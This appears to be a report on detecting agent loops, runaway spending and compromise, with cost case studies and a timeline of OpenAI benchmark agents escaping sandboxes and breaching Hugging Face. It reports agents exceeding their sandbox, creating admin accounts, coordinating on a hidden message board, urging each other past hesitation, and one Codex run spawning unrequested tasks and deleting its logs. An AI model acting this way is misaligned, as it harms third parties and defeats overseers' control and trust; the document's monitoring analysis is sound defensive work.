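| OpenHands | Same action ending in an error | 3 |
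| OpenHands | Agent messages in a row without progress | 3 |
| OpenHands | Two action-result pairs taking turns | 6 cycles |
| Gemini CLI | Identical calls in a row | 5 |
| AG2 | Identical calls in a row | 3 |
| Crush | Matching steps among the last 10 | More than 5 |
| OpenClaw | Repeated calls without progress | 10 for a warning, 20 for a block |
| LangGraph | All steps, repeated or not | 25 |

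These thresholds look like matters of judgment, and the best choice depends on the agent. Evidence from Chen and colleagues supports waiting for more than one repeat. When Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with a compressed history, 48% of its runs with a loop failed, compared with 12% of the others. About half the runs with a loop therefore succeeded, and an operator who ended every run at its first repeat would lose them. The difference in failure rates may also exaggerate the harm loops do, because a hard task can cause both repetition and failure.

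OpenClaw has a second guard that is on by default. It activates after the software compresses the conversation and retries a step, and it ends the run if the agent repeats a call and gets the same result. The timing fits the finding that agents are more likely to repeat a call after losing the record of it.

### A slow job and a stuck retry

Suppose Maria's agent starts a 40-minute test job and checks its status once a minute. Another agent tries once a minute to download last night's report with an expired access token. Each agent sends exactly the same request every time. The results below are invented.

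| Minute | Result for the agent checking the job | Result for the agent fetching the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | running, 75 of 3,000 tests done | access denied |
| 2 | running, 150 of 3,000 tests done | access denied |
| 3 | running, 225 of 3,000 tests done | access denied |
| 4 | running, 300 of 3,000 tests done | access denied |
| 5 | running, 375 of 3,000 tests done | access denied |

A rule that stops an agent after five identical requests in a row would stop both agents at minute 5, even though Maria's agent would have done nothing wrong and her job would still need 35 minutes. A second rule that also compares results would let her agent continue, because every status is new. With OpenHands' threshold for errors, the second rule would flag the stuck download at minute 3.

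Results matter even more when an agent has learned to avoid useless repeats. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer steps that got it out of a loop over steps that kept it there. Before training, 29.9% of its repeated calls returned new information. After training, the loop rate was far lower, and 69.8% of the remaining repeats returned new information. A detector that checked only requests would therefore be wrong about most of the trained agent's repeated calls.

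Comparing results doesn't always work. Many servers would report only "running" until the job was done, so from minute 4 Maria's agent would match OpenHands' rule for identical actions and results. The monitor could also miss the stuck agent if every error message included a new reference number, because the results would all look different. It could remove numbers before comparing, but that would also remove the count of finished tests, the only evidence that Maria's job was making progress.

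A monitor can avoid some of these mistakes by treating status checks separately. OpenClaw has a detector for known status-checking calls that show no change, and its *loop detection* guide advises users with false alarms to raise the thresholds or switch off only the detector responsible. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* lets a developer exempt a tool that repeats harmlessly. A deadline would be simpler for Maria's job, which normally takes 40 minutes. The monitor could ignore repeated status checks and raise an alert if the job was still running after 80 minutes.

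### Reworded requests and alternating steps

A rule that flags repeated actions can also miss a stuck agent that changes its wording, for example by rephrasing the same issue tracker search for help with a locked file.

| Search | Reports found |
|---|---|
| "file locked" | 118 and 204 |
| "cache file lock error" | 118 and 204 |
| "cache.py cannot open locked file" | 204 and 118 |
| "test fails because file is in use" | 118 and 204 |

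All four requests have different fingerprints, so a rule that compares tools and arguments finds no repeats. Requiring the results to match as well doesn't help, because the requests still differ. The monitor could compare the results alone, ignoring their order, and detect that the last three searches found nothing new. But this would fail if the tracker added a different irrelevant report each time.

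Some detectors look for near repeats instead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one while testing models. If an agent submitted three or more answers in a row without running any code between them, the software used GPT-4o mini to check whether the answers all meant the same thing, and ended the run if they did. Counting submissions first reduced the number of calls to GPT-4o mini.

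*pi loop police*, an add-on for a coding agent, uses fixed thresholds. It steps in when the agent's reasoning over four turns is at least 85% similar, or when at least four of its last ten file reads are rereads of files that haven't changed since the first read. Another rule blocks the agent from searching for the same text in three different places. This may stop an aimless search, but it could also block an agent that searches several folders for a function's name before renaming it, as a careful programmer would.

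Rules that count identical calls in a row miss loops that alternate between different steps. When an agent makes an edit, undoes it and makes it again, the undo resets the count. The comment in *koda-core* presents this as an advantage because a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing never triggers the rule, but an agent that repeated a useless cycle of those steps all night wouldn't trigger it either.

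Counting repeated steps within a window can still miss a loop. Crush's rule requires a step to appear more than five times in the last ten, so it misses two steps that alternate perfectly, because each appears only five times. OpenHands' rule for alternating pairs would catch this loop after six cycles, provided the text matches. OpenHands compares the agent's written thoughts along with its actions, so an agent that explains the same edit differently each time could still escape detection.

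### Counting generations of calls

Another approach counts how many calls led to the current one, whatever those calls contained. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, uses it in Lambda, which runs small programs called functions in response to events such as a message arriving in a queue. If a function puts its output in the queue that triggers it, every run causes another. In August 2026, AWS (2026) extended its protection against such loops to all commercial regions.

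AWS Lambda attaches a short record to each event and passes it along the chain. An example from AWS ends in "43e12f0f:5", where "43e12f0f" identifies the function and 5 is the number of times the same original event has caused it to run. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda stops the next run after about 16 runs in one chain. This works even if every message is different, so it would catch a loop that a rule that looks for repeats would miss.

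The count is reliable only if every service in the chain passes the record on. Lambda can detect loops that pass through Amazon's main queue, storage and notification services, or through custom channels in its event service. It can't currently detect loops that pass through the DynamoDB database, and it may miss a loop if a function in it was built with an outdated version of Amazon's programming tools.

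A similar counter could work for agents. The operator's software would give the main agent a count of zero and add one each time an agent started another. If two agents kept answering each other, the software could add one for each reply, even if the wording changed. The OpenTelemetry records described earlier link each step to the one that started it, so a monitor could calculate the count from them.

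Such a counter measures depth, not the total number of agents. If every agent starts two sub-agents and the limit is 16, the sixteenth generation alone would have 65,536 agents. An operator worried about multiplying sub-agents also needs to count all the agents in a run. Great depth doesn't prove that a loop is a runaway. In *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a discussion on an AWS forum, a user had designed a chain to call itself repeatedly, and Lambda stopped it after the sixteenth call.

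### Checking for progress

Progress checks address the main problem with the other methods, which is that an agent can repeat itself usefully or do new things that achieve nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating an agent as stuck if its state hasn't changed in k steps. This check would easily catch a case reported on Google's forum, *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, in which an agent kept taking identical screenshots of a web page that wasn't changing.

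Coding agents need a better measure, because nearly every edit changes the state. If Maria's agent keeps making and undoing an edit, the monitor can detect this by comparing the code with all its earlier versions. When the agent is trying to pass her two contradictory tests, the monitor can record the largest number of tests that have passed together, which will stay at one however many new edits the agent tries.

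A long period without improvement doesn't prove that the task is impossible. An agent working on a difficult proof may try many ideas before one works, so the number of proved results could stay at zero for most of the run. The monitor can report the time since the last measurable improvement, but somebody has to decide how long is reasonable for that task.

The flaky test has the opposite problem, because an unchanged result can be progress. Suppose the agent has tried to repair a test that used to fail one time in fifty. It runs the test four times and passes each time. A strict rule would treat the fourth pass as a useless repeat of the others. But an unrepaired test would have a 92% chance of passing four times in a row, so the agent has learned very little about whether the repair worked. The chance of n passes without a repair is:

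0.98ⁿ

The chance falls to about 5% after 150 passes and about 0.03% after 400. Every pass adds a little evidence, even though the request and the result are the same each time. For this task, the number of test runs completed out of the planned 400 measures progress much better than the number of new results. The monitor can use this count only if Maria or her software has recorded the plan.

### False alarms that users have reported

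Public complaints show that loop detectors interrupt harmless work, sometimes in ways their published thresholds don't explain. In *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, a user called LyalinDotCom reported that Gemini CLI displayed a loop warning while a single search of a large code folder was still running. One command can't trigger a rule that requires five identical calls, so another check presumably caused the warning.

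*[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a correct answer that the code editor Cursor cut off as a suspected loop. A user had asked for an internet address in binary, which contained a long row of zeros. Cursor's staff agreed that this looked like a false alarm. The user found that the answer came through if the model put the digits in a code block, so the detector was sensitive to the answer's layout as well as its content.

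Cursor's staff have also acknowledged that loop detection can go off by mistake during long tasks with many changes, in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*. Cursor can also miss real loops. In reply to another complaint, *Opus started processes in loop*, the staff wrote that an agent can get stuck repeating the same terminal commands and that the team was working on better detection.

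Complaints like these can't show the false alarm rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many harmless runs finished without a warning. They probably also undercount missed loops, since a user who leaves an agent running overnight may notice only a large bill.

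## Documented runaways and what they cost

The public also tends to hear about runaways because of a large bill. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare, although the evidence ranges from dated public posts to a single news article. Two were loops. In the third, an agent rented far more computing power than its task needed, and in the fourth, an agent kept starting new tasks.

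### A ledger entry that an agent couldn't repair

A global financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and allowed it to read and change the billing databases. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) reports that the agent called a formatting tool when it reached a corrupted null value (a null marks a field as empty). The tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. With no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

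The original source for the $50,000 cloud bill is Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on field observations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and by Google's threat analysts. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same case, and Churchill cites that article, so the three publications amount to one source. The support is fair. Mandiant investigates incidents professionally, but the financial company is anonymous and outsiders can't check the bill or the logs.

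The accounting agent's calls cost about $3.30 each, which is unusually high. Tokita, in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, reports that the OpenClaw project ran 100 coding agents at once and spent $1,305,089 on 7.6 million requests in a month, or about 17 cents a request. The accounting agent made calls only about 1.4 times as fast as OpenClaw's monthly average but spent money about 28 times as fast. Four calls a second is also faster than a language model usually replies, so the agent probably sent many calls in parallel or was paying for some other service.

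Churchill doesn't explain how the company noticed. The earliest signs were the formatting tool's repeated failures on the same record. If the agent repeated an identical call, a rule that triggers on three identical errors would have caught it within about a second, after it had spent about $10. If the agent varied the correction each time, a monitor could still have counted the attempts on that record.

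### Two agents that kept asking for clarification

In 2025 a team called GetOnStack ran four agents that researched market data for users. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), one agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and the exchange continued for 11 days. The team put the total cost at $47,000.

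The first-hand account is a post by the engineer Teja Kusireddy on Towards AI. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* (Data Party THU) repeats it in the team's own voice. Other retellings disagree about the mechanism. The newsletter *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* describes an analyzing agent and a verifying agent that kept asking each other for confirmations and changes, which fits ZenML's summary. *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) instead describes all four agents in an infinite retry loop.

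The difference affects which detector would have worked. Counting identical errors would catch most retry loops but would miss an exchange of clarifications in which every call succeeds and the wording changes. ZenML's version deserves more weight because it follows the team's account closely, while Carpenter gives no source for the retries.

The costs don't add up in any version:

| Week | Cost | Average per day |
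|---|---|---|
| 1 | $127 | $18 |
| 2 | $891 | $127 |
| 3 | $6,240 | $891 |
| 4 | $18,400 | $2,629 |
| Total | $25,658 | |

More than $21,000 is unaccounted for. The 11 days also fit poorly. If they were the last 11 days of the four weeks, they fell within weeks 3 and 4, when the team spent $24,640. That is at most $2,240 a day, about half the $4,273 that the headline figures imply. Spending in a fifth week could explain the difference, but ZenML says the whole $47,000 was spent within four.

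The bill had also risen sevenfold by week 2, before a loop in the last 11 days could have started, so something else must have caused part of the rise. It may have been another failure described in the same account, in which agents reloaded entire sets of documentation for every request and cost $1,350 a day instead of the expected $30. ZenML doesn't make clear whether this happened in the same system.

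ZenML also points out that the story promotes GetOnStack's product, a platform for running groups of agents safely. A named engineer published the story, so it has better support than an anonymous rumor. There is fair evidence that a loop occurred, but only weak evidence that it cost $47,000.

The team found the loop only when somebody checked the spending. According to the newsletter, they had assumed costs were rising because more people were using the system. Dividing the bill by the number of users or finished research requests would have tested that assumption in week 2.

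### A hobby network and five large servers

DN42 is a network where volunteers practice using the technologies that connect the internet. On May 9, 2026, an agent using the account JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could connect and index the network. Its instructions didn't allow it to write code in repositories, and it mentioned that its user's key for Amazon's cloud service would expire the following week. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) quotes this request and the conversation it started among DN42's members.

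In *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, Cross (2026) reports that volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide. The agent later submitted its own plan to scan at 20 gigabits a second, with spare capacity in case a server failed. It rented five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. Cross estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could handle the job.

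The user shut the agent down after 24 hours, by which time the bill was $6,531.30. That averages about $54 per hour for each of five servers, far more than such a server normally costs to rent. Duplicate resources probably explain the difference. According to Cross, when a deployment failed, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt created duplicate servers and load balancers, which divide traffic among servers. However, the agent had planned an oversized system before anything failed.

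Outsiders also influenced the run. Lan Tian describes members teasing the agent and trying to trap it in a tarpit, a system that feeds an automated reader endless text to waste its resources. Cross attributes most of the bill to the duplicate deployments, but the activity outsiders influenced counts as compromise, so the case isn't purely a runaway.

This is the best documented of the four cases. Lan Tian took part in the community, published four days after the first request, and reproduced dated messages. Cross is less reliable and mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator, although the agent named its user as JertLinc in its first message. The duplicate-deployment explanation and the later reduction of the bill to $1,894 come from Cross, so they have weaker support than the original bill.

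DN42's members were suspicious of the agent on the first morning, and one worried that building an index would involve scanning everybody's machines. The agent's plan was another early signal, because a person could have compared its five servers with the size of the job. The bill was a slow signal. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing runs about a day behind agents' spending, and this whole incident lasted about a day.

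### One prompt and 826 child tasks

The fourth case is the most expensive and has the weakest support. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on July 10, 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check the interface of one part of a product. Codex started 826 child tasks and switched from GPT-5.5 to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol/Ultra without asking the user to confirm either. The work spread from the interface to servers, login systems, audits and release preparation.

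Cross dates the public disclosure to September 26 but doesn't name the user or say how long the run lasted or how the user noticed it. Cross reports that Codex deleted most of its own logs. The user recovered about 2,550 old conversation threads, which contained metadata but no record of what the agent did. No first-hand account has turned up, and the missing logs would make one hard to check.

The token count also raises doubts about the $78,000 estimate. One cluster of 104 child tasks reportedly logged 147.9 billion tokens. At the average price OpenClaw paid, about $2.16 per million, that cluster alone would have cost about $320,000, four times the estimate for the entire run. Cached input could explain some of the difference. The counters may also have counted the same tokens more than once, for example if the total is a sum of running totals taken at different moments.

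Cross doesn't describe what the child tasks produced, so it's unclear whether this was a runaway. It was one if the tasks repeated or undid each other's work, but if they built a working login system that nobody had requested, it was out-of-scope activity that made real progress. Either way, it wasn't a simple loop, because the run grew by adding tasks and widening its goal.

Extra agents can raise token use quickly, as a better documented example shows. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer account rulestack, describes a single prompt in November 2026 that kept Anthropic's coding agent working for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of the tokens, about two-thirds.

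In the Codex case, the number of child tasks could have raised an alarm long before it reached 826. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that only a little over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a given week. A limit of three would interrupt many of those users, but a hundred child tasks from one request to check an interface would be very unusual. The user could also have reviewed the change of model and the first work on login systems, since both were visible.

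The next table summarizes the signals and the evidence.

| Case | Trigger | How people noticed | Signal available earlier | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Corrupted value, then a failed tool | Unknown | Repeated failures on one record | Fair |
| GetOnStack | Agents asking each other for clarification | The team checked its spending | Cost per user or per finished request | Fair for the loop, weak for the cost |
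| DN42 scan | Oversized plan, then repeated deployments | The user saw the charges, by Cross's account | The written plan and the number of servers | Good for the bill, weaker for its cause |
| Codex run | Child tasks beyond the original request | Unknown | Child tasks, change of model, new systems | Weak |

### Dollars per hour

The table converts each cost to an hourly average, which makes the cases easier to compare with ordinary heavy use. It includes OpenClaw's cost for the month and the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher uses. It also includes a case Wiggers describes, in which intruders used stolen credentials to run AI models on a three-person agency's account, leaving it with a $14,000 bill in one day.

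| Activity | Duration | Calls or tasks | Cost | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Under 1 hour | Over 15,000 calls | About $50,000 | At least $50,000 |
| GetOnStack | 11 days | Unknown | $47,000 | $178 |
| DN42 scan | 24 hours | Unknown | $6,531, later $1,894 | $272, later $79 |
| Codex run | Unknown | 826 child tasks | $78,000, estimated | $3,250 if it lasted one day |
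| OpenClaw | 1 month | 7.6 million requests | $1,305,089 | About $1,800 |
| Median OpenAI researcher | 1 day | Unknown | $2,400 | $100 |
| Stolen credentials | 1 day | Unknown | $14,000 | $583 |

The two longer runaways cost less per hour than OpenClaw's intended use. The stolen account's hourly cost was between those of the DN42 scan and OpenClaw, so you can't tell from the rate of spending whether the cause was a mistake, an intruder or useful work.

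The GetOnStack loop cost about $4,300 a day, less than twice as much as the median OpenAI researcher. If a large company set an alarm at $4,000 per person per day to catch such a loop, many of its ordinary users could set it off.

Median daily use is enough to roughly estimate the share of researchers who would set off the $4,000 alarm, if the logarithms of daily use follow a bell curve with the same spread as in OpenAI's mid-August figures ($600 at the median, $7,000 at the 90th percentile). Cross gives a median of $162 for July.

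| Period | Median daily use | Alarms a day per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $162 | About 5 |
| Mid-August 2026 | $600 | About 16 |
| Figures published in November 2026 | $2,400 | About 39 |

The spread may have changed since August, so the other two rows are only approximate. The threshold still doesn't stay useful for long, because at the monthly doubling that Emberson estimated, the median researcher would pass $4,000 about three weeks after reaching $2,400.

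A small team could have used a much lower threshold. GetOnStack spent $18 a day in its first week, so an alarm at $100 a day would have gone off in week 2. Even an alert at $1,000 could have helped, although Carpenter, who sells a tool for limiting agents' spending, argues that it comes too late. At the loop's average rate, it would have arrived in under six hours, and somebody who read it and stopped the agents then would have avoided about 98% of the bill.

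The accounting agent is much easier to catch because it spent about $830 a minute. An alarm set at $1,000 within any five minutes would go off after about 72 seconds. A researcher who spread $7,000 evenly over an eight-hour day would spend about $73 in five minutes, and OpenClaw's hundred agents together averaged about $150. Bursts would sometimes exceed these averages, but both are far below the alarm's threshold.

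The same alarm would miss the GetOnStack loop, which averaged $15 every five minutes, and the DN42 scan, which averaged $23. It would also go off within a minute during a run like OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, but an operator who deliberately starts thousands of agents can approve the spending beforehand.

An alarm this fast needs live data. The operator can estimate model costs from each call's token count as soon as the call finishes, but charges from other services may appear only on the cloud bill. If the bill lagged by a day, the accounting agent's loop would have ended about 23 hours before anybody saw the charge.

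### How often runaways happen

Somebody found each of these four cases and chose to publish it, and both steps are more likely when a failure is expensive. Suppose there are 10,000 runaways in a year. People stop 9,990 of them before they cost $50, and the other ten cost more than $5,000 each. If people publish half of the expensive cases and one in 5,000 of the cheap ones, readers will see five expensive cases and about two cheap ones. About 70% of the published runaways would be expensive, compared with 0.1% of all runaways.

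Commercial interests also affect which cases spread. GetOnStack and Carpenter offer products that would limit such losses, and the newsletter promotes an automation business. Their stories may be true, but none of them has much reason to report a loop that a user stopped after 30 seconds. Quick stops like that probably account for some of the interruptions in Anthropic's Claude Code data.

Lists of incidents have the same gap. Cross notes that the DN42 case appears in awesome-agent-failures, a public collection on GitHub. Such a list can show that a certain failure is possible, but it doesn't record how many runs finished normally, so it can't be used to work out how often the failure happens.

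Company surveys at least have a known number of respondents. Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most enterprises running agents had experienced at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third involved direct financial loss. Cross doesn't name a sponsor. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), published the same month, draws on a survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders. Rubrik Zero Labs is the research arm of Rubrik, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the finding that many organizations lack the controls to govern their agents.

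"Agent-related incident" covers much more than runaways, and a survey of companies doesn't measure risk per run. If each of a company's n runs has the same independent chance p of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose half the companies in a survey report an incident. If each has 100 runs a year, the chance of an incident on any one run is about 1 in 145. If each has 10,000 runs, it is about 1 in 14,400. The survey result would be the same, but an operator would need very different monitoring in the two cases.

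Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyzed 3,808 of the company's own Codex sessions. In 52 of them (1.4%), the agent used goal mode, in which the software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. Those 52 sessions used half of all input tokens, about 72 times as many per session as the rest.

Relux Works blames polling, where the agent repeatedly checks whether something has finished. At each check, the agent rereads a conversation that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so waiting can cost more than working. But 1.4% isn't a runaway rate, because some of the 52 sessions may have done useful work between checks, and ordinary sessions may have contained loops that the count doesn't cover.

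The source-code scan by Hou and colleagues found confirmed failures in 0.7% of repositories, but it counted code that could run away, whether or not it ever did. None of these sources gives the share of all agent runs that become runaways. An operator could estimate that share for its own agents by having people label a random sample of finished runs, including the cheap and uneventful ones.

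## Signs of compromise, and the 2026 Hugging Face case

Some of the runs that use the least compute in such a sample may be the most harmful. An agent can read a password and send it to a stranger in two tool calls, using little compute and repeating nothing. To catch such a run, a monitor has to check who made each call, whether it served the task, which system it reached and what permissions it used.

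### What changes in a trace

Suppose an intruder copies the access token that Maria's agent uses for the issue tracker. The agent's own trace will look normal, but the tracker's log may show someone using the token to export every ticket at three in the morning, from a network address the agent has never used, when no run was active.

When an agent follows a planted instruction, every call still comes from the right program with the right token, but some have nothing to do with the task. For example, the agent reads the manual for a software package, then opens a file of passwords and uploads it to a server that only the manual mentions.

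Out-of-scope activity also comes from the right program, but the unexpected steps usually serve the task. For example, the test-fixing agent got into the database with a password it had found.

| Sign | Stolen key | Planted instruction | Out-of-scope activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller and location | Often new | Unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| Link to the task | None | None, though real work may continue alongside | Direct, but by a route the operator did not allow |
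| New destinations | Any system the key opens | Often one that the planted text names | Systems that might hold an answer or a way around an obstacle |
| Credentials | The agent's own, in somebody else's hands | The agent's own, or others that the text asks for | Others that the agent finds for itself |
| Permission changes | New accounts or keys that outlast the stolen one | Whatever the outsider wants | New rights that remove an obstacle |
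| Just before the first odd step | Nothing relevant in the operator's trace | Text from outside, such as a web page | An error or a refusal |

An investigator should first look in the trace for what happened just before the odd behavior. If the agent was denied access and then searched for passwords, that suggests it was working around an obstacle. Reading a web page and then making an unrelated upload suggests that the agent followed an instruction planted in the page. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an agent that meets an obstacle may search for help and find planted instructions.

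Stolen model access left Wiggers's three-person agency with a $14,000 bill for one day. For a company that small, the spending alone was a strong sign of compromise. Six median researchers at OpenAI use more than that in a day, so a monitor there would need other evidence, such as an unfamiliar caller or a model the account had never used.

Attackers can do damage even faster with stolen cloud keys. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* retells a report by the security company Sysdig about an intrusion on May 10, 2026, in which an AI agent apparently did the work after the initial break-in. The attacker took two cloud credentials from a public notebook server, used them from 11 network addresses and copied a database in under an hour. If one machine normally uses a key from one address, a monitor can raise an alert as soon as a second address appears. This rule works less well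 for a company whose sub-agents run on rented machines, since each may legitimately have a new address.

Failed logins can also be a sign of compromise. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* points out that legitimate operations rarely produce hundreds of authentication failures in ten minutes across four different systems. An agent stuck with an expired token can also produce hundreds of failures, but they normally come from one system in reply to one request. Failures on several systems suggest that someone is looking for a way in. Kaspersky, which sells security software, gives no error rate for this sign, and a botched password change could trigger it across a whole company.

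Permission changes are rare enough to check one by one. A diligent agent repairing a test may open hundreds of new web pages, but it has no reason to create an administrator account. When the operator has given a run no internet access, even one successful request to an outside destination shows that something has gone wrong. Both signs appeared in OpenAI's systems before its agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026.

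### A hacking test that reached another company

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could download software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted.

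According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the company's production machines and download four private code repositories.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, estimated that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board in Artifactory and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. The agents that found the board used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal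 research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The counts are fairly well supported. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to its sender, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts have gaps, they cover only a bit over 90% of that activity. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found errors in its work and expect that they missed others.

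The trouble mostly began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. An impossible task can send an agent into a loop, but these agents looked for another way to get a passing score. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part. Before a run starts, an operator can plan to watch an agent more closely if it has a large budget and a task that no model has ever finished.

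A progress check that counted new results would have shown rapid progress, because the agents kept finding new credentials and entering new systems. None of this work raised their scores. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many of the agents had found the right answer days earlier but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would reject how they had obtained it.

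OpenAI's own agents went beyond their task without an outsider steering them, so for OpenAI this was out-of-scope activity, but it was a compromise for Hugging Face because outsiders were using credentials that didn't belong to them. The messages between agents make the case harder to classify. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognizing that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

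The sender in that exchange was another of OpenAI's own agents, so an investigator looking for an intruder would not have found one. In a trace, the exchange still looks like a planted instruction, because text arrives in a tool's output and urges the agent to do something its operator never requested.

### The alarms at OpenAI

The earliest known warning came in late May, during model training, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board in Artifactory. The team also found several cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

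At 20:15 UTC on June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Within 22 minutes, they created two new accounts with the same rights. A rule that reported every new administrator account would have raised an alert that evening.

An alert did come on June 27, for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services answer. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

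The agents kept their access for another week. Late on July 4, their heavy activity made Artifactory unavailable, and an alert followed on July 5. This time the responders found an unauthorized account and evidence that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and started a rebuilt version.

High request volume helped detection here only because it took Artifactory down. If the agents had made fewer requests, Artifactory would have kept running, and they might have kept their access for longer.

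OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at that point, or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The team in late May and the responders on June 27 had both seen the board, so OpenAI already had the information that connected the three events, but it had not reached those leaders.

Evaluations resumed on July 7. At 12:06 a.m. on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page on the internet. The page was harmless, but the agents weren't supposed to be able to reach any outside page. This request came about three days before the agents took any data from Hugging Face's production systems.

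They first did that at 04:38 on July 11 and remained active there until July 13. OpenAI's published timeline lists no alert in those three days. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent system had broken in. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 on July 19, when its security software detected unusual identity-related calls, which involve accounts and access rights, connected with Artifactory. The calls were part of a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion because agents were still misbehaving six days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, because its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

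| What the agents did | Start (UTC) | When OpenAI picked up the activity that led it to step in | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | June 26, 20:15 | July 5, 19:50 | 9 days |
| Reached the internet after evaluations resumed | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days |
| Took data from Hugging Face's production systems | July 11, 04:38 | July 19, 12:03 | 8.3 days |

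Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 on July 19, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of Artifactory's underlying servers. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

### The alarms at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company detected the intrusion using AI. A language model sorts its security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and the correlation between several of those signals exposed the intrusion.

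On July 27, the company published a detailed timeline. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), includes a count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The staff reconstructed them from logs the agents had left on an outside computer and matched them with Hugging Face's own records.

That averages about 163 actions an hour, fewer than the 200 calls Maria's agent makes in an ordinary hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for July 11, the busiest day, or about 320 an hour. The recovered logs may be incomplete, but the count also includes actions outside Hugging Face's systems. A call rate limit high enough for useful agents would probably not have stopped this intrusion.

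Errors were a better clue. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face. Kaspersky says the company's defenses blocked numerous attempts over several days without anybody reacting, and that monitoring software often logs blocked attempts as routine information. Kaspersky recommends raising their priority automatically when the number jumps, because hundreds of blocked attempts mean somebody is still trying, even if a single one usually means the defense worked.

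noze, summarizing the July 27 timeline, reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools did produce signals during the attack. But their severity was not raised as it should have been, and nobody put them together while the agents were active. This seems to conflict with the earlier statement, which credited correlation with finding the intrusion. Both can be true if the correlation worked but came late. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on July 13, after the security team had cut off network access, so Hugging Face took less than 58 hours from the first theft to notice and respond. OpenAI took more than eight days.

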